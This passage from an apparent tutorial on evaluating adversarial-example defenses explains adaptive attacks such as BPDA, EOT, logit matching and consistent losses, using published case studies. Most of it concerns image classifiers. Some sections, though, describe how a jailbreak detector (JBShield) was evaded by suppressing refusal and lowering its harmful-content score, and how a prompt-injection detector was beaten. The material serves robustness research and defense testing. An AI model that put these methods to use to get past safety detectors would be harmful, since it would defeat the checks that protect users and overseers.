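| Random patch search | Confidence values and detector scores | Very noisy averages, rounded scores | Works without gradients or λ |
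| Transfer from an unfiltered copy | Gradients of the substitutes only | Substitutes that err on different photographs | Searches without random feedback |

Three other candidates would add less. Random labels would mislead the Boundary Attack, which uses the least information, at least as badly as they mislead the patch search. FAB stops at or very near the boundary between two labels, where the filter's next random setting may well restore the correct one. Croce and Hein skipped FAB for that reason in three of their nine tests of random defenses, and in the other six it did far worse than APGD. A second PGD run with the DLR loss takes little compute and would help if the classifier's logits were badly scaled, but the tester should report it as a variant of the first attack.

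## Finding the component a defense depends on and attacking it

An attack on a defense's own mechanism has to be designed for that defense, so a tester cannot take one from a library. The fullest record of designing such attacks is the 2020 study in which Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen defenses. It records their first guesses about each defense, the experiments that failed and what they changed afterward, whereas earlier papers mostly presented only the attack that finally worked. They suspected that this omission was one reason so many people proposing defenses had reused old attacks.

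### The thirteen defenses

All thirteen defenses came from papers at ICLR, ICML or NeurIPS, three leading machine-learning conferences, so independent reviewers had considered them interesting and sound. When two defenses shared an idea or seemed likely to fail in the same way, the team kept only one. The team reported results for every defense on its initial list, so it did not choose these thirteen because they had failed. The list is not a random sample, so it is weak evidence of what share of all published defenses would fail. The researchers who proposed twelve of the defenses confirmed that the attacks worked, and those who proposed the thirteenth did not reply.

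Tramèr and colleagues thought the defenses' proposers had run weaker adaptive attacks because of poor method rather than a lack of tools, since the techniques for stronger attacks were already public. They grouped what had worked into six themes.

| Theme | What it means in practice | Defenses it applied to |
|---|---|---|
| Attack the full defense, or something close to it | Include steps such as image cleaning in the search, and avoid unnecessary loss terms | 7 |
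| Target the important parts | Find the one or two components whose failure is enough | 6 |
| Change the objective to simplify the attack | Aim for one chosen wrong label, or imitate an ordinary image's internal values | 6 |
| Use a consistent loss | Make sure a higher loss means a stronger attack | 5 |
| Try other ways to optimize the loss | Use more steps, more restarts or a search without gradients | 5 |
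| Train against a strong adaptive attack | Expect little from adversarial training that used a weak one | 3 |

Each attack stays as close as possible to plain gradient descent on a suitable loss. The team added complications only when something simpler had failed, and their attacks were consistently simpler than the adaptive attacks in the original papers. A simple attack is easier to repair because there are fewer possible reasons for its failure.

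### A design procedure

The case studies follow much the same course, which can serve as a procedure for other defenses.

1. Read the code and write down what the defense computes, from the raw input to the final decision. A paper's theory may explain why the defense should work, but an attacker faces the program. One of the thirteen papers described its adaptive attack in two different ways, and the code showed that the proposers had run the weaker version.
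2. Find out which part stops existing attacks. Run a standard attack and record the intermediate values, such as logits and detector scores. In one defense the largest logit was near 0 and the others were near −200, a gap that makes the usual cross-entropy loss hard to optimize.
3. Remove or replace parts one at a time, and attack what remains.
4. State the condition a successful input must meet. For a classifier with a detector, it might be that the label is wrong and the detector's score is below 0.5.
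5. Turn that condition into a loss, a single number that tracks how close an input is to meeting it.
6. Optimize the loss as simply as possible, usually with PGD.
7. If the attack fails, find out why, revise the condition, the loss or the search, and try again.

Writing down what the defense computes can be enough to reveal its weakness. Known-answer detection, a defense against prompt injection, gives a language model a question with a known answer alongside the suspect text. A wrong answer suggests that instructions in the text have diverted the model. *How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM* (2025) describes this mechanism formally and identifies a structural flaw in it. A handwritten attack based on the flaw reliably evaded the detector without white-box access or heavy computation.

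Stating the condition clearly can also make a complicated loss unnecessary. A detector by Hu and colleagues accepts an image only if the classifier's answer stays stable under random noise and a gradient attack can change the label within a few steps. Hu and colleagues tested the detector with a four-term loss, and the attack did poorly. Tramèr and colleagues reduced the problem to finding a wrongly labeled image that is stable under noise but close to a boundary between classes. They made an adversarial example with very high confidence and blended it with the original photograph. They then used a binary search to adjust the blend, moving it toward the boundary if the image was too far away and back from it if noise changed the answer. On CIFAR-10 this reduced accuracy to 0%, and the detector caught none of the images.

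### Removing one part at a time

When an attack succeeds only after the tester removes a component, that component may provide real robustness, or it may just interfere with the attack's search for an adversarial input. A defense called Ensemble Everything Everywhere illustrates how to tell which. It gives a network noisy copies of a photograph at several resolutions and takes a separate prediction from each of several layers. An operation called CrossMax then rescales these predictions and, for each class, returns the third-highest score across the layers.

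AutoAttack left the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" classifier with 61.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) replaced CrossMax with a plain average, which made the network much easier to attack. They then tested the original network on adversarial examples built against the altered one. Accuracy fell to 32.6%, compared with 54.0% when they ran PGD directly on the original. The transferred examples succeeded on many images where the direct attack had failed, so CrossMax had been masking gradients. Averaging over the defense's randomness, taking more steps and changing the loss reduced accuracy to 11.3%. These figures come from 100 test images, but the drop of about 50 points is far too large to be sampling error.

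Removing parts of a defense can also help a tester decide when to stop. ME-Net discards a random share of an image's pixels, reconstructs the image from the rest and then classifies it. Tramèr and colleagues reduced its accuracy from 35% to 15% but could not understand why their attack did no better. They removed the discarding and reconstruction steps, attacked the bare classifier, and could not reduce its accuracy below 10%. Training on reconstructed images had apparently made the classifier itself slightly robust. An attack on the full defense was therefore unlikely to reduce accuracy much below 15%.

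### "The Odds are Odd"

Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *The Odds are Odd*, proposed a detector based on how images respond to noise. Adding random noise to an ordinary photograph barely changes the classifier's logits. Adding noise to a typical adversarial example tends to move the logits back toward the true class. The detector measures this movement. Let $y$ be the class the classifier predicts for input $x$, $i$ any other class, $z(x)_i$ the logit of class $i$, and $\delta$ the random noise. The detector computes

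$$\bar\Delta_{y,i}(x)=\mathbb{E}_{\delta}\Big[\big(z(x+\delta)_i-z(x+\delta)_y\big)-\big(z(x)_i-z(x)_y\big)\Big]$$

This is the average amount by which noise helps class $i$ catch up with the predicted class. The detector rejects the input if the value for any class exceeds a threshold. (It also standardizes the values for each pair of classes, which does not affect the argument.)

On one CIFAR-10 network, the detector caught 99.1% of ordinary PGD examples and flagged 0.2% of clean photographs. Roth and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack that had broken an earlier randomized defense. They averaged each PGD step over 100 draws of the noise, so that the image would keep its wrong label when the detector added noise. The detector still caught 71.4% of these examples, while flagging 4.5% of clean photographs.

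Tramèr and colleagues saw no obvious fault in this evaluation. To understand why the attacks failed, they split the statistic into two terms:

$$\bar\Delta_{y,i}(x)=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\delta}\big[z(x+\delta)_i-z(x+\delta)_y\big]}_{s_1}+\underbrace{z(x)_y-z(x)_i}_{s_2}$$

The noise-sensitivity term, $s_1$, is large when noise often switches the prediction to class $i$. The confidence term, $s_2$, is large when the classifier strongly favors its predicted class on the noise-free input. An input passes if $s_1 + s_2$ is small.

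Suppose an attacker wants the model to label a photograph of a dog "truck", and the threshold is 3. The following numbers are invented, and each pair of logits gives the truck score first and the dog score second.

| Input | Logits without noise | Average logits with noise | $s_2$ | $s_1$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real photograph of a truck | 8, 2 | 7, 2 | 6 | −5 | 1 |
| Dog altered by PGD | 40, 5 | 25, 12 | 35 | −13 | 22 |
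| Dog altered as little as possible | 6.1, 6 | 4, 8 | 0.1 | 4 | 4.1 |
| Dog altered by PGD averaged over noise | 40, 5 | 33, 6 | 35 | −27 | 8 |
| Dog altered to match a truck's logits | 8, 2 | 7, 3 | 6 | −4 | 2 |

PGD keeps raising the classifier's confidence long after the label has changed, because its loss keeps improving as confidence rises. The confidence term becomes far larger than it is for a real truck, so the detector flags the image. An attack that looks for the smallest possible change stops just past the boundary between dog and truck. Its confidence term is tiny, but a little noise pushes the image back across the boundary, which raises the noise-sensitivity term. Averaging PGD over noise, as Roth and colleagues did, lowers the noise-sensitivity term but leaves the confidence abnormally high.

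A successful image must therefore resist noise about as well as an ordinary photograph, and the classifier must be no more confident about it. The simplest way to get both is to imitate an ordinary photograph. The attacker picks a real photograph $x_t$ from another class and searches for an altered image $x'$, within the usual limit of 8/255 per pixel, that minimizes

$$\big\|z(x')-z(x_t)\big\|_2^2$$

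This method, called logit matching, directly brings the confidence term to a normal level, because that term depends only on the logits computed without noise. If $x'$ has the same logits as a real truck, the classifier is exactly as confident about it as about the truck. The formula does not control how $x'$ responds to noise, so some images could still fail on the noise-sensitivity term.

Logit matching fooled the classifier every time, and the detector caught only 17% of the images. A much slower version of the detector, which tested each image with ten kinds of noise, caught 10%. Each added test is another chance for a false alarm, so every test has to be more lenient to keep the overall false-alarm rate fixed.

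Tramèr and colleagues then averaged the matching objective over the noise:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\delta}\Big[\big\|z(x'+\delta)-z(x_t)\big\|_2^2\Big]$$

The detection rate fell to 0%, below the rate at which the detector flags clean photographs, and the attack still fooled the classifier every time. Roth and colleagues had averaged over the same noise, but with the ordinary PGD objective, and averaging worked only with an objective suited to the detector.

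Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019), in *Are Odds Really Odd?*, independently found nearly the same attack. They matched the average logits of a whole class, with and without noise, instead of those of one photograph. With thresholds set to flag 5% of clean photographs, the detector caught at most 2.2% of their images at any of four noise levels. Under the same conditions, it caught between 49% and 88% of the images from an attack that only averaged over noise.

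Hosseini and colleagues also tried to repair the detector. They trained a new one to recognize images made by logit matching, and it caught 62.7% of them. When they aimed their attack at this detector as well, detection fell to 1.7%. They then trained a detector repeatedly against fresh attacks on itself, and it still caught only 2.9%. Their results suggest that the weakness lies in using logits as evidence and that a better threshold would not have helped.

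Tramèr and colleagues expected logit matching to fail if the detector were combined with an adversarially trained classifier, because it is hard to make such a classifier reproduce the logits of an image from another class. A tester would then need a different objective, perhaps one that controls the confidence term more directly.

### Losses that track success

With logit matching, the attacker can fool the classifier and evade the detector by optimizing for a single target. More often, the attacker has a separate score for each goal and must combine them, which is easy to get wrong.

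Suppose each input gets one score for fooling the classifier and another for evading the detector, and a score is positive when the input succeeds. Input A scores 10 for fooling the classifier and −1 for evading the detector. Input B scores 1 on both. Maximizing the sum of the scores selects A, with 9 against B's 2, but the detector catches A. Maximizing the smaller of the two scores selects B, with 1 against A's −1, and B both fools the classifier and evades the detector.

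A better optimizer would not fix the sum, because A does have the higher total. Tramèr and colleagues call a loss consistent if higher values always mean a stronger attack. In this example, the minimum also gives the attacker a clear test, because it is positive only when the input meets both conditions.

Weighting the scores may not help. If the attacker multiplies the detector score by $\lambda$, B overtakes A once $\lambda$ exceeds 4.5. But a third input, C, scores −1 and 10, so it evades the detector easily but leaves the label correct. B beats C only if $\lambda$ is below about 0.22, so no single weight puts B first. The weighted objective suggested earlier for the photograph filter and its detector has the same weakness, so a tester who uses it should try several weights and be ready to replace the objective.

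Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021), in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, call the problem perturbation waste. The attacker can change each pixel only so much, and an attack that optimizes a weighted sum of the classifier and detector losses may use up that allowance fooling the detector by a wide margin while the label stays correct. One of their two remedies, selective gradient descent, avoids using steps on a condition the image already meets. It works on the classifier until the label is wrong, then on the detector, and returns to the classifier if the label becomes correct again.

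Their other remedy, orthogonal gradient descent, deals with steps that undo each other. Suppose the classifier score rises fastest in the direction (1, 2) and the detector score in the direction (0, −1). A step along (1, 2) raises the classifier score but lowers the detector score, which makes the image easier to detect. Removing the part of the step that affects the detector leaves (1, 0). A small step in that direction still raises the classifier score and leaves the detector score unchanged.

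Bryniarski and colleagues broke four published detectors this way. One was the Honeypot defense, whose proposers had reported that attacks succeeded 2% of the time. When the detector was set to flag 5% of clean images, selective steps succeeded 99.8% of the time and orthogonal steps 100%. At an extreme setting that flagged half of clean images, selective steps succeeded 50.5% of the time and orthogonal steps 93%. Avoiding steps that undo each other therefore mattered more at the stricter setting.

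Even a careful evaluation can use an inconsistent loss. Yin and colleagues built a defense with one detector for each class. A base classifier labels the image, and the defense rejects it if the detector for that label gives a low score. Tramèr and colleagues thought the evaluation was so well done that they initially expected the defense to hold. The adaptive attack in the original paper first changed the label and then raised the highest score among the detectors for all the wrong classes. But the defense uses only the detector for the predicted label, so if the classifier labels an image "truck", raising the "airplane" detector's score doesn't help the attack.

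For each wrong class, Tramèr and colleagues made the classifier predict that class and then raised only that class's detector score. They kept the best result. Robust accuracy fell from 30% to 11%.

A variant of the defense has no base classifier and predicts the class whose detector gives the highest score. The original attack on it maximized the highest score among the wrong classes. If the correct "dog" detector gives 8 and the highest wrong detector gives 5, raising both by 4 increases this loss from 5 to 9, but the prediction is still "dog". A loss based on the difference between the correct score and the highest wrong score reduced robust accuracy from 55% to 37%. Doubling the number of steps and adding restarts lowered it by only about another point, so the defense probably has some real robustness.

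Consistency is still only a guideline. Another of the thirteen defenses, EMPIR, takes a majority vote of three networks. Tramèr and colleagues attacked the average of the networks' probabilities, although they knew this did not match the voting rule. The attack reduced accuracy to 1.5%, so they saw no need for a better loss.

### A simple weakness in a complicated defense

Li, Bradshaw and Sharma (2018), in *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?*, used models of what images of each class look like, whereas most classifiers learn to map an image to a label. Their classifier picks the class under which the input is most probable, and a separate detector can reject inputs that look unusual. They hoped adversarial examples would lie far from the kinds of images the models had learned. In their main gradient-based tests, the attacker could compute gradients through the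 classifier but did not know about the detector.

The theory behind the defense is elaborate, so Tramèr and colleagues worked from the source code. For every class, the program draws ten random vectors meant to summarize the image. It uses each vector to reconstruct the image and predict a label. It then adds four terms: how closely the reconstruction matches the image, how well the predicted label matches the class, and two terms for the probability of the vector. It combines the ten totals into one logit for the class. For CIFAR-10, the defense starts from features that VGG, a standard network, extracts from the image. A detector then rejects the input if the predicted class probabilities differ too much from those typical of the predicted class.

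Running PGD for longer and drawing more random codes achieved little. The team next tried random changes to the images, with many restarts, and accuracy on handwritten digits fell below 50% after a few thousand trials. The changes themselves mattered little, because the classifier's scores varied so much from run to run that it mislabeled even unaltered test images 5 to 10% of the time. An attacker could resubmit the same image until the classifier mislabeled it. With a 5% chance of error per attempt, at least one of 50 independent attempts would succeed about 92% of the time. Having the classifier draw more random codes would fix this flaw but make it slower.

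The team still wanted adversarial examples that worked reliably, so they compared the four terms across classes. Only the label term differed much. The other three added nearly the same amount to every class's score, so they hardly affected which class won, and including them in the attack wasted effort. PGD on the label term alone, with 100 random codes per step instead of ten, brought accuracy below 5% on both digits and CIFAR-10. Although this attack was not designed to evade the detector, the detector caught only 20% of the digits and 10% of the CIFAR-10 images.

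Tramèr and colleagues first tried to get past the detector by minimizing its statistic directly, which was slow and did not work. They then altered each image so that the defense decoded the same labels from it as from an ordinary image of another class, which succeeded 99% of the time on CIFAR-10. Later they noticed a simpler attack that they had overlooked. Everything in the CIFAR-10 defense depends on the VGG features, so if an altered image of a dog has the same features as a real image of a truck, the classifier and the detector will treat it as a truck. Matching those features succeeded every time and let the attacker ignore the random codes, the four terms and the detector.

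On handwritten digits, the attacks succeeded 90% of the time. The team then fixed the classifier's random draws, which did not affect its accuracy, to find out whether the attack or the randomness had caused the other 10% to fail. With the draws fixed, they ran PGD on the label term and stopped as soon as an image also fooled the detector. This attack succeeded every time.

### Revising a failed attack

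The procedure also applies to language-model defenses. JBShield, a jailbreak detector, uses a language model's internal activations to compute two scores for each prompt, one for harmful content and one for signs of a jailbreak. It flags the prompt only if both scores are too high. The JBShield paper modified GCG, the gradient-based suffix search, to target these scores and reported that the attack never succeeded.

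To defeat JBShield, a prompt must get the model to comply and bring at least one of the scores below its threshold. *Revisiting JBShield* describes three attempts to write an objective for this, each tested on 100 harmful requests to Llama 3 8B. The first objective suppressed a pattern of activations associated with refusal, but it worked on only 6 requests because JBShield flagged nearly all the others.

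The researchers then targeted the detector's two scores, one for jailbreaks and one for harmful content. Lowering both with equal weight worked on 14 requests, because changes that reduced one score tended to raise the other. Lowering only the jailbreak score always evaded the detector but never produced a harmful answer. Lowering only the harmful-content score worked on 47 requests.

Their final objective combined refusal suppression with a penalty on the square of the harmful-content score. The penalty's gradient fades as that score approaches zero, so the search can focus on suppressing refusal once the prompt evades the detector. The paper reports a 53.4% success rate for this objective, compared with 50% for lowering the harmful-content score alone, but those rates leave out requests for which the search produced no candidate suffix. Each objective succeeded on 47 of the full 100 requests.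 By this count, the gain came from no longer targeting the jailbreak score, and adding refusal suppression made no difference.

Adapting an attack can also make it worse. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) compares adapted and unadapted versions of three automated attacks on eight defenses. The adapted version did worse in 8 of the 24 attack-defense pairings. A tester should keep the original attack in the evaluation, and has reason to look for a flaw in the adapted version if it does worse. ME-Net's proposers had tried two adaptive attacks that did much worse than their modified PGD. Tramèr and colleagues took this as evidence that those two attacks did not suit the defense.

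An attack that suddenly works very well needs checking too. In the original version of their paper, Zhang and colleagues ran several successive attack stages and measured each stage's pixel limit from the previous stage's output instead of the original photograph, so the changes could reach ten times the permitted size. One of the defense's proposers found the error, and the corrected attack still broke the defense. For the corrected PGD attack, Zhang and colleagues used one program to save the finished images to disk and a separate program to test them against the original photographs and the unmodified defense.

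## Attacking defenses that hide gradients or use randomness

Gradient masking makes the images that fool a model harder to find with gradients, but it doesn't remove them. An attacker can search without gradients or transfer examples from another model, and can often recover a usable gradient.

Athalye and colleagues use the term "obfuscated gradients" for defenses whose design necessarily produces unhelpful gradients, as opposed to networks that happen to learn them during training. They describe three forms and a countermeasure for each.

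### How a defense loses its gradient

A shattered gradient is missing or wrong. Rounding shatters the gradient because its slope is zero almost everywhere and undefined at the jumps. Numerical error can do the same by accident. One of the thirteen defenses that Tramèr and colleagues broke took the exponential of its scores and then the logarithm. Mathematically, the two operations cancel, but they made the computed gradients unstable, and removing them broke the defense. In *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), overconfident classifiers trained on voting data had zero gradients, a problem the DLR loss was designed to avoid, and a modified version of that loss solved it.

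A fully differentiable model can also have useless gradients. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) describes a classifier with a small differentiable network in front of it. The classifier's accuracy under attack appeared to be 90.8% on a sample of CIFAR-10 images, but its true robust accuracy was below 20%.

A defense produces stochastic gradients when it makes random choices each time it runs, such as adding noise to the image or switching off some of the network's units. The attacker can compute a correct gradient for one set of choices, but the defense will make different ones when it classifies the attacker's finished image.

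Vanishing and exploding gradients come from long chains of computation, such as a preprocessor that improves the image over many rounds. The gradient through the chain is a product with one factor per round. Over fifty rounds, factors of 0.5 shrink the gradient to about 10⁻¹⁵ of its size, and rounding errors can exceed what is left. Factors of 1.5 multiply it by more than 600 million.

### Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation

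Software computes a gradient in two passes. The forward pass runs the image through the model to get the loss. The backward pass works back from the loss to the pixels, multiplying by the slope of each step. If a single step has zero slope, the product becomes zero and so does the gradient that reaches the pixels.

Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA) replaces only the derivative of the step that hides gradients. Let $g$ be that step, $f$ the classifier after it, and $s$ a smooth function with $s(x)\approx g(x)$. Each round of the attack goes as follows.

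1. Run the current image $x$ through the real defense, including $g$, and compute the loss.
2. Work back from the loss to the output of $g$ as usual.
3. Pass the gradient through $g$ using the slopes of $s$.
4. Take an ordinary PGD step with the result.

$$\nabla_x L\big(f(g(x)),y\big)\;\approx\; J_s(x)^{\top}\,\nabla_u L\big(f(u),y\big)\Big|_{u=g(x)}$$

Here $J_s(x)$ is the matrix of partial derivatives of $s$ at $x$. Many preprocessors return an image close to their input, so the simplest choice is $s(x)=x$. Then $J_s(x)$ is the identity matrix, and the formula reduces to the classifier's gradient at the preprocessed image.

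Suppose an image has two pixels, and a preprocessor rounds each to the nearest tenth. The classifier subtracts its dog score from its truck score:

$$m = 4g_1 - 2g_2 - 1.7$$

where $g_1$ and $g_2$ are the rounded pixels. It answers "dog" when $m$ is negative and "truck" when $m$ is positive. The original image is (0.535, 0.375), and the attacker may change each pixel by up to 0.03.

The true gradient is (0, 0), because a tiny change to either pixel leaves its rounded value the same. PGD therefore never changes the pixels. BPDA treats the rounding as if it had slope 1 and gets (4, −2), so each step of 0.01 raises the first pixel and lowers the second.

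| Step | Image | After rounding | $m$ | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.535, 0.375 | 0.5, 0.4 | −0.5 | Dog |
| 1 | 0.545, 0.365 | 0.5, 0.4 | −0.5 | Dog |
| 2 | 0.555, 0.355 | 0.6, 0.4 | −0.1 | Dog |
| 3 | 0.565, 0.345 | 0.6, 0.3 | 0.1 | Truck |

The first step has no visible effect, but the attack continues in the same direction until both pixels cross a rounding threshold. BPDA often needs more steps than an attack with exact gradients because its gradients are approximate.

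The real rounding has to stay in the forward pass. If the attacker dropped it there too, the final image would appear to have $m = -0.13$, and the attacker would discard an image that works. In Athalye and colleagues' experiments, replacing the step in both passes either was many times less effective or did not work.

BPDA's effectiveness depends on how closely its substitute approximates the original operation. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (2022) re-examined BaRT, a defense that applies a random series of image transformations. An earlier evaluation had used BPDA with smooth approximations for every transformation. Some of these approximations were poor, and a single poor one can ruin the gradient for the whole series. An attack was stronger when it used exact gradients for the differentiable transformations and BPDA only for the rest.

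*Keep It Real* (2025) tested defenses that compress and reconstruct an image before classification. One compression model held up well against attacks that used its true gradients, but its accuracy collapsed when BPDA used a separately trained network as the substitute. Another model, which produces more realistic reconstructions, largely kept its accuracy, and the true gradients gave the strongest attack on it or close to it. At twice the usual pixel limit, though, the substitute sometimes gave a stronger attack on this model too. It makes sense to run both attacks when both gradients are available.

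### Expectation over Transformation

Expectation over Transformation (EOT) generalizes the averaging suggested earlier for the random photograph filter. Let $r$ be the defense's random choices and $f_r$ the classifier under those choices. The attacker repeats three operations.

1. Draw $n$ fresh settings $r_1,\dots,r_n$ from the distribution the defense uses.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss under each setting.
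3. Average the $n$ gradients and take a PGD step.

$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_r\big[L(f_r(x),y)\big]=\mathbb{E}_r\big[\nabla_x L(f_r(x),y)\big]\approx\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla_x L\big(f_{r_i}(x),y\big)$$

A classifier that adds noise to a two-pixel image shows why the average matters. With equal probability, it either adds 0.1 to both pixels or subtracts 0.1 from both. It then computes its truck score minus its dog score from the noisy pixels $u$ and $v$:

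$$m = 10(u-v) + 50(u+v-1)^2 - 2.5$$

The original image is (0.50, 0.50), and either kind of noise gives $m=-0.5$, so the label is always "dog". The limit is again 0.03 per pixel.

The gradient is (30, 10) when the noise is positive and (−10, −30) when it is negative, so PGD raises both pixels in the first case and lowers both in the second. An attack that draws one noise value per step therefore moves the pixels back and forth. An attack that always uses positive noise reaches (0.53, 0.53) after three steps. At that point, $m$ is 0.88 under positive noise but −1.52 under negative noise, so the real classifier still outputs "dog" half the time.

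The average of the two gradients is (10, −10). Following it raises the first pixel and lowers the second, a direction that neither gradient gives alone. After three steps the image is (0.53, 0.47) and $m$ is 0.1 under both kinds of noise, so the classifier now always outputs "truck".

Real defenses have far more than two random settings, so $n$ must be large enough to give a stable average. Athalye and colleagues found ten draws sufficient for one defense. Zhang and colleagues, attacking the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" defense, saw no consistent improvement beyond 100 draws in a test on 32 images. If the defense is also non-differentiable, the attacker can use BPDA within each draw and then average. EOT changes only how the attacker estimates the gradient, so the attacker still needs an objective suited to the defense, as with the noise-based detector in "The Odds are Odd".

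### Reparameterization

A preprocessor that runs a long optimization loop gives vanishing or exploding gradients, but its output often has a simple form. Suppose it repeatedly moves two pixels toward each other until they are equal. Every output is then $(z, z)$ for some number $z$, and the preprocessor does not change images of this form. The attacker can therefore search over $z$ without differentiating the loop.

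In general, the attacker looks for a differentiable function $h$ whose outputs the preprocessor $g$ does not change:

$$x'=h(z),\qquad g(h(z))=h(z)\ \text{ for all } z$$

1. Find a $z$ for which $h(z)$ is close to the original image $x$.
2. Compute the gradient of the attack's objective with respect to $z$, through $h$ and the classifier only.
3. Update $z$ and repeat, keeping $h(z)$ close to $x$.
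4. Submit $h(z)$ to the full defense, loop included.

Athalye and colleagues applied this to Defense-GAN, which protects a classifier of handwritten digits. Its image generator $G$ turns a short list of numbers $z$ into a picture of a digit. The defense uses gradient descent to find the generated picture nearest to each incoming image, and classifies that picture instead. The attack minimized

$$\|G(z)-x\|_2^2 + c\cdot\ell\big(G(z)\big)$$

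where $\ell$ is small when the classifier gives a wrong label and $c$ balances the two goals. It found generated digits that fooled the classifier every time, with an average change 1.46 times as large as an undefended classifier required. A preprocessor that always found the nearest generated picture would leave these digits unchanged, so it would give no protection.

The actual program does not always find the nearest picture. It moved the attackers' digits slightly, so the condition $g(h(z))=h(z)$ failed in practice, and the change was enough to make the attack fail. Athalye and colleagues discovered this by submitting the digits to the full defense. They then switched to BPDA and succeeded on 45% of the digits.

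### Nine defenses from one conference

Athalye and colleagues checked for obfuscated gradients in all nine defenses accepted at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2018 that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven relied on them. The attacks defeated six of those seven completely and Defense-GAN partly. The table gives the accuracy left under attack for each defense used alone. The datasets and pixel limits differ, so the results can't be used to rank the defenses.

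| Defense | What it does | Form of obfuscation | What worked | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Turns each pixel into a string of ones and zeros | Shattered | BPDA | 0% |
| Input transformations | Compresses images or rebuilds them from patches | Shattered, some also stochastic | BPDA and EOT | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Flags images by their distance from neighbors | Shattered | High-confidence examples | 5% |
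| Stochastic activation pruning | Switches off units at random | Stochastic | EOT | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Changes the image's size and position | Stochastic | EOT | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Moves an image toward more probable ones | Vanishing | BPDA | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Replaces an image with a generated one | Vanishing | BPDA | 55% |

The method in the third row is a slight exception. Its proposers told Athalye and colleagues that they had meant it only as a way to study adversarial examples, not as a defense. Breaking it required neither BPDA nor EOT, since examples built to make the classifier very confident got past the detector even though the attack ignored the detector.

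Several defense papers had considered the right attack and dismissed it. "Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization", which defends by randomly resizing images, tested an attack on a small, fixed collection of sizes and positions, which left 32.8% accuracy, and called attacking a much larger collection "computationally impossible". EOT does not need to try every combination, because it samples a new size and position at each step. It reduced accuracy to zero, even when an image counted as broken only if the classifier got it wrong ten times out of ten. "PixelDefend" had argued that its procedure was too long to differentiate through. BPDA treated the whole procedure as if it returned the image unchanged when computing gradients, and accuracy fell from 46% to 9%.

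Thermometer encoding shows how a weak attack can also damage training. With ten levels, the encoding turns a pixel of 0.66 into 1111110000. The original classifier was adversarially trained with an attack designed for such strings, and its accuracy against that attack was 80%. BPDA, which replaced the encoding's sudden steps with ramps, cut accuracy to 30%. Ordinary adversarial training without the encoding gave about 50% at the same limit, so the combination was weaker than adversarial training alone. This happened because the encoded classifier had learned to resist an attack that rarely found the worst images.

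The two defenses without obfuscated gradients both used adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues' classifier kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when each pixel could change by up to 0.031, in line with the original claim. Cascade adversarial training, a variant, kept 15% at half that limit, close to the 16% its proposers had reported. Both results apply only to the conditions tested. Athalye and colleagues note that training only on ℓ∞ examples gives limited protection under other measures of distance, and that others had found adversarial training difficult on ImageNet, a much larger image dataset.

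### k-Winners-Take-All

After the 2018 study, most researchers who proposed defenses tried to show that their defenses did not hide gradients. Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019), in *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, instead tried to destroy the gradient. They argued that earlier defenses had failed because an attacker could still approximate the hidden gradient, and that their defense would leave no gradient to approximate.

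A neural network applies an activation function to the output of each layer. The usual one, ReLU, sets negative values to zero. The k-Winners-Take-All function, or k-WTA, keeps a layer's $k$ largest values and sets the rest to zero:

$$\phi_k(\mathbf{y})_j=\begin{cases}y_j & \text{if } y_j \text{ is among the } k \text{ largest elements of } \mathbf{y}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

If a layer's outputs are (0.90, 0.51, 0.50, 0.10) and $k=2$, the function returns (0.90, 0.51, 0, 0). If a tiny change to the image makes the outputs (0.90, 0.50, 0.51, 0.10), it returns (0.90, 0, 0.51, 0). If the next layer multiplies the second value by 3 and the third by −3, their combined contribution jumps from 1.53 to −1.53. A change like this in an early layer can change which outputs are kept in every later layer. In the version with the best reported results, $k$ was a tenth of each layer's size.

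The result is a jagged loss surface. Tramèr and colleagues plotted the gap between the correct class's logit and the next highest while moving an image in a random direction. Changes of less than 0.1% were enough to make the gap jump, and between jumps it stayed nearly level. The gradient describes only the small plateau on which the image sits, so it doesn't show how the loss changes past the next jump. When they ran PGD for 400 steps, ten times as many as in the original evaluation, the loss swung up and down, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by chance.

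Xiao and colleagues also argued that BPDA would fail, because the attacker would need a smooth substitute in every layer and the errors would add up. This may be true, but Tramèr and colleagues did not need such a substitute and left finding one as an exercise. The only black-box attacks in the original evaluation were transfer attacks. Nobody had tried an attack that queries the defended model directly and measures the slope of its loss over a wider area.

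Tramèr and colleagues estimated that wider slope from $M=20{,}000$ random perturbations of the image at every step. They give the formula as

$$g(x)=\frac{2}{\sigma M}\sum_{j=0}^{M/2}\Big[\nabla_x L\big(f(x+\delta_j),y\big)+\nabla_x L\big(f(x-\delta_j),y\big)\Big],\qquad \delta_j\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2)$$

with $\sigma=8/255$, the same as the pixel limit. Each perturbation $\delta_j$ appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. This is the same idea as EOT, except that the defense itself isn't random and the attacker supplies the noise.

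There is a catch in this formula for anyone who wants to reuse it. Averaging slopes gives the slope of the average loss only if the loss has no jumps. Suppose the loss is 0 when a pixel is below 0.5 and 1 when it is above. The slope is 0 on both sides, so the average slope is 0 too. But the average loss over noise does rise as the pixel approaches 0.5, because more of the noisy copies land above it. Comparing loss values, not slopes, captures this:

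$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_\delta\big[L(f(x+\delta),y)\big]\approx\frac{1}{M\sigma^2}\sum_{j=1}^{M/2}\delta_j\Big[L\big(f(x+\delta_j),y\big)-L\big(f(x-\delta_j),y\big)\Big]$$

This finite-difference estimate matches the approach Tramèr and colleagues describe before giving their formula, and it is the safer choice when the loss consists of flat regions.

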